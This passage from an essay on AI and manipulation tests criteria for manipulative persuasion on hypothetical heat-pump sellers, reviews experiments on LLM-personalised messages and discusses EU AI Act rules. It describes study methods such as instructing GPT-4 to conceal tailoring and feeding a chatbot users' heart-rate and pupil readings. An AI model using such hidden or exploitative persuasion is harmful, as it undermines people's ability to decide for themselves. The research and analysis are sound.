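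A message can even manipulate people because everyone can see it, as in a wartime case that Klenk takes from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. They didn't expect those soldiers to believe the promise, but hoped that white soldiers would hear it and stop trusting their black comrades. The US Army did withdraw the black units. Incompatible messages are therefore a warning sign of manipulation, but their absence is only weak evidence against it.

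### Would the message change if the facts changed?

Every tailored message depends on facts about the recipient, so it is more revealing to ask whether it also depends on facts about what she is deciding. Ruth would have said something else to the Khans if the back bedroom were already warm. Colin would have told them about the poisoned family whatever state their boiler was in, and Gareth hasn't looked up the grant at all.

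A more careful Colin might check that each danger applied to the house before he mentioned it. Each sentence would then depend on the facts, but he would still leave out anything that counted against buying. The test therefore has to cover what a speaker omits as well as what he says. Requiring that his conclusion could change would be too strict, because a party's canvasser can give a voter honest reasons even though everyone knows she will recommend her own candidate.

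If it also covers omissions, this seems the best of the three criteria. It explains why Ruth's use of data is harmless and why she has no reason to keep the neighbours apart. But applying it requires knowing what a speaker would have said in other circumstances. This is easier to find out about a program than about a person, because an investigator can change one fact and ask the program again.

### How the accounts judge the sellers

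On the indifference view, Colin and Gareth are manipulating people and Ruth isn't, because only she chooses her words to show each household its reasons. Klenk gives an example much like Colin's visits: a campaign uses generative AI to make an advertisement with "foreign"-looking people because such pictures best stir up racial hatred. Ruth would be a harder case if she tailored her facts only because doing so sells more pumps. She would then resemble the politician who gives good arguments because they win votes.

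On the hidden-influence view, only Gareth is clearly manipulating people, because his method depends on each household not knowing what he told the others. Colin is manipulating the Khans if they don't realise he is using their fear, but perhaps not if they do. Ruth may be hiding something too, if she learned about the baby from a data broker and doesn't say so. That might wrong the Khans by invading their privacy, but it doesn't make her facts manipulative. Susser and his colleagues would agree, since they require a manipulator to exploit a weakness as well as hide the influence.

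Personalists have the most to say in favour of tailoring. Wojtyła's norm requires anyone dealing with a person to take account of that person's ends, and a seller can't do that without knowing what the customer's ends are. Ruth took more account of the Larsens by telling them not to buy than she would have by putting the same leaflet through all three doors. Colin knows just as much about the Larsens, but he uses their plans only to frighten them.

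### Zaire sees through it

Zaire, the advertising expert nearing thirty, is harder to judge. Advertisements for baby products make her doubt her plan not to have children, even though she knows why she is seeing them. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her, and finds it especially pernicious that the advertisements work despite her understanding.

The three criteria only partly support him. Zaire's age may be a weak point, but it also matters to anyone deciding whether to have children. The advertisers could show everybody the same pictures without embarrassment. But Zaire's own plans make no difference to what they send, and that does count against them. They would keep sending the advertisements to a woman who had firmly decided against children, as long as enough others her age bought prams.

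Klenk's definition also fits the case less well than he suggests. It requires the manipulator to aim at the change in question, and the advertisers presumably want Zaire to buy a pram, not to have a baby. If they chose a picture of a sleeping infant because it sells prams, they are acting manipulatively towards her as a shopper. But her doubts about her life are a side effect, as it would be if a video recommender tuned for watch time left a viewer believing that heat pumps are a fraud.

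Defenders of the hidden-influence view could say that Zaire knows why she is seeing the advertisements but not how they are changing her feelings. Klenk anticipates this reply with another case. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her, and she believes that the site favours whatever stirs up emotion. She still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. But Marianne may be no different from Zaire, since she too may notice her resentment only after it has built up.

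A personalist would object that Zaire had made a decision about her own life and that the advertisers took no account of it. The complaint is fair but modest, because she can still think the matter over and may be right to have doubts. A friend who asked whether she was sure could have raised the same doubts but, unlike the advertisers, would want to hear her answer.

### Early experiments on tailored messages

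Early findings conflicted on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz and colleagues ran seven studies, with 1,788 people in total, using OpenAI's models to write advertisements and appeals tailored to people's personalities, moral values or politics. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

In their final study, the researchers had ChatGPT write advertisements for 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier. Each advertisement was tailored to the person's most pronounced trait. For people low in conscientiousness, an advertisement for a weekend in Rome included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" People whose first advertisement was tailored said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people whose first advertisement was generic. When the researchers compared each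 person's answers to both versions, the gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, neither comparison showed a significant difference. All the amounts were hypothetical.

Another of the studies put people in roughly Zaire's position. The researchers told some of its 471 participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had also designed them for different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed how well the tailoring worked. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for political messages, which moved opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100. Labelling them as AI-generated made no significant difference.

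Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring in a much larger experiment. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political messages for most of the 8,587 Americans who took part. For some, it was given between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. These tailored messages raised support for a policy by 4.8 points on average and generic ones raised it by 6.2, but the difference wasn't significant. Messages tailored using nine facts were no more persuasive than those using one. On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the generic messages did significantly better than the tailored ones.

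The researchers told GPT-4 to conceal the tailoring because they wanted the largest possible effect and knew that voters dislike being targeted this way. The tailored messages were therefore attempts at hidden influence, but they were no more persuasive than the generic ones. The researchers used nearly the same instructions for the generic messages, again telling GPT-4 to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasion. On Klenk's account, both kinds of message are manipulative for the same reason, and tailoring is not an additional one.

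### The 81% that wasn't an effect of tailoring

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them.

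That comparison changes both the debater and the data. To isolate the effect of the data, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant, but withdrew that claim in September 2026, in *Author Correction*, because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. With only 150 debates in each of these two groups, the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring or with none.

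*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) repeats the misreading despite the correction. It gives 81.2% as the effect of personalisation and wrongly describes personalisation's decisive role as a matter of consensus. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personalisation also had only a small effect in the 2025 experiments with 77,000 people, as *Tailored to you* (2026) notes.

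### Donations, heartbeats and pupils

Some newer experiments test more than opinions about policy. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, let people give away part of a real bonus of only ten cents. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, people read charity appeals written as social media posts by GPT-4.5 or humans. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different sort of person. Tailoring helped in the second experiment. In the first, the clear result was that posts tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse.

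*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with GPT-4o that appealed to people's own moral values increased support for transgender rights. But the control group had no such conversation, so the main result doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed.

The question of whether a tailored message gives someone reasons or exploits their weak points becomes sharper when the message draws on data about their body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot about opinions they held. In half the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the readings, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's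 view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them.

The ratings advantage shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers told people about the sensing. Since they always did so halfway through, tiredness or practice may have caused the change instead. A more basic problem is that the chatbot received the readings together with instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. In a preliminary check, however, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the chatbot had only the instructions.

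A speaker can't learn from a widened pupil whether his listener should change her mind. A teacher also watches faces, but to find out whether her students have understood. The chatbot asked questions less often when it had the readings, with a question mark in about 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without them. Wei and colleagues don't know whether this is why it persuaded more people, and the whole result needs repeating because there were only 24 participants.

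### Why the studies disagree

According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, individualised messages generally do better than generic ones, though the studies differ in what they target, compare and measure. But only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

| Study | What the model used | Comparison | What people did | Effect of tailoring |
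|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, final study | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | Rated it and named a price | Clear for Rome, not for sneakers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic or political facts | Generic message | Gave their view of a policy | None detected overall |
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic or political facts | GPT-4 without them | Gave their view before and after a debate | Uncertain |
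| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | Generic appeal | Donated, reacted and rated | A gain in one of two experiments |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without readings or related instructions | Rated the chatbot and gave their view before and after | Positive, in a very small study |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Liking an advertisement is easier than changing your mind about NATO, and Matz and colleagues found weaker effects on what people would pay than on how they rated the message. Most of their tests also compared messages that suited a person with messages that suited someone else, so a difference could mean that a good match helps or that a bad match puts people off.

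The kind of data may matter too. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that ten demographic facts were too little information for a fair test. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), answered that these are the facts campaigns actually have, and that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes. They agreed that richer data or better models might give a different result. GPT-4's messages may also have relied on wrong assumptions about what various groups think, or on a single stereotype of each group.

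The explanation most relevant to manipulation is that people's reasons differ more on some subjects than on others. One traveller wants nightlife in Rome and another wants ruins, so a tailored advertisement can show each a good reason to go. The case for supporting NATO is much the same for every reader, so mentioning the reader's occupation may waste space in a 200-word message. If this is right, tailoring works best on subjects where it can give each person a good reason, which is also where it is easiest to defend. But people's fears differ too, and none of these experiments compared Ruth's method with Colin's.

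Companies may soon have much richer data than the experimenters did. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of what chatbots remember about their users. The chatbots had created 96% of the memories without users asking them to, and 28% contained information that EU privacy law treats as sensitive. A chatbot that has stored someone's goals and beliefs over months might be much better than GPT-4 was at finding the reasons that matter to her, or her weak points.

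### What EU law forbids

If the three households live in Dublin, an AI system that does the sellers' work falls under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1) of the Act bans two forms of manipulation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

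Point (a) prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

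The word "subliminal" suggests the hidden-influence view, which Klenk says has entered policy documents. But recital 29, in the Act's preamble, also mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The ban could therefore cover somebody in Zaire's position, if the advertisements overpowered her judgement and were likely to do her significant harm.

On the whole, point (a) is closest to the accounts on which a manipulator interferes with someone's reasoning or gets them to make a mistake, because it depends on what happens to their ability to decide. On the indifference view, many more systems would be manipulative, including some that leave the customer's judgement intact. Klenk holds that a system can be at fault even if nobody meant it to distort anyone's behaviour, and this is also true under the Act, where the effect is enough. A personalist would find the harm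 requirement too narrow, because a company can use people without harming them.

A chatbot that frightened Mr Doyle into spending his savings on an unsuitable pump might well violate point (b), because of his age and small pension. The Khans' anxiety about their baby isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so they would have to rely on point (a). Gareth's statements about the grant are plainly deceptive, but if the households end up with good pumps, significant harm is hard to find. Older EU consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive selling with or without AI, would be more useful against him.

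Political advertising has its own regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if they collected the data from the person herself and she explicitly agreed to this use. Even with her consent, they may not target her by profiling that uses sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. That rules out using several of the facts that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4. Personality traits aren't on the list as such, although there is somewhat better evidence that tailoring messages to them works.

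Political advertisements must also carry a label, the name of whoever paid for them, and a notice of whether they are targeted. These rules fit the hidden-influence view best, because they are meant to let voters see what advertisers are doing and refuse to take part. They don't require a message to be true or to show voters their reasons. If tenants and landlords had both agreed to the use of their data, a candidate could promise tenants a rent freeze and promise landlords the opposite without breaking the targeting rules.

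The regulation provides for a public repository of online political advertisements, where a journalist could find the two promises and print them side by side. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a chatbot that talks with a voter in private and infers from her questions which promise she would like to hear.
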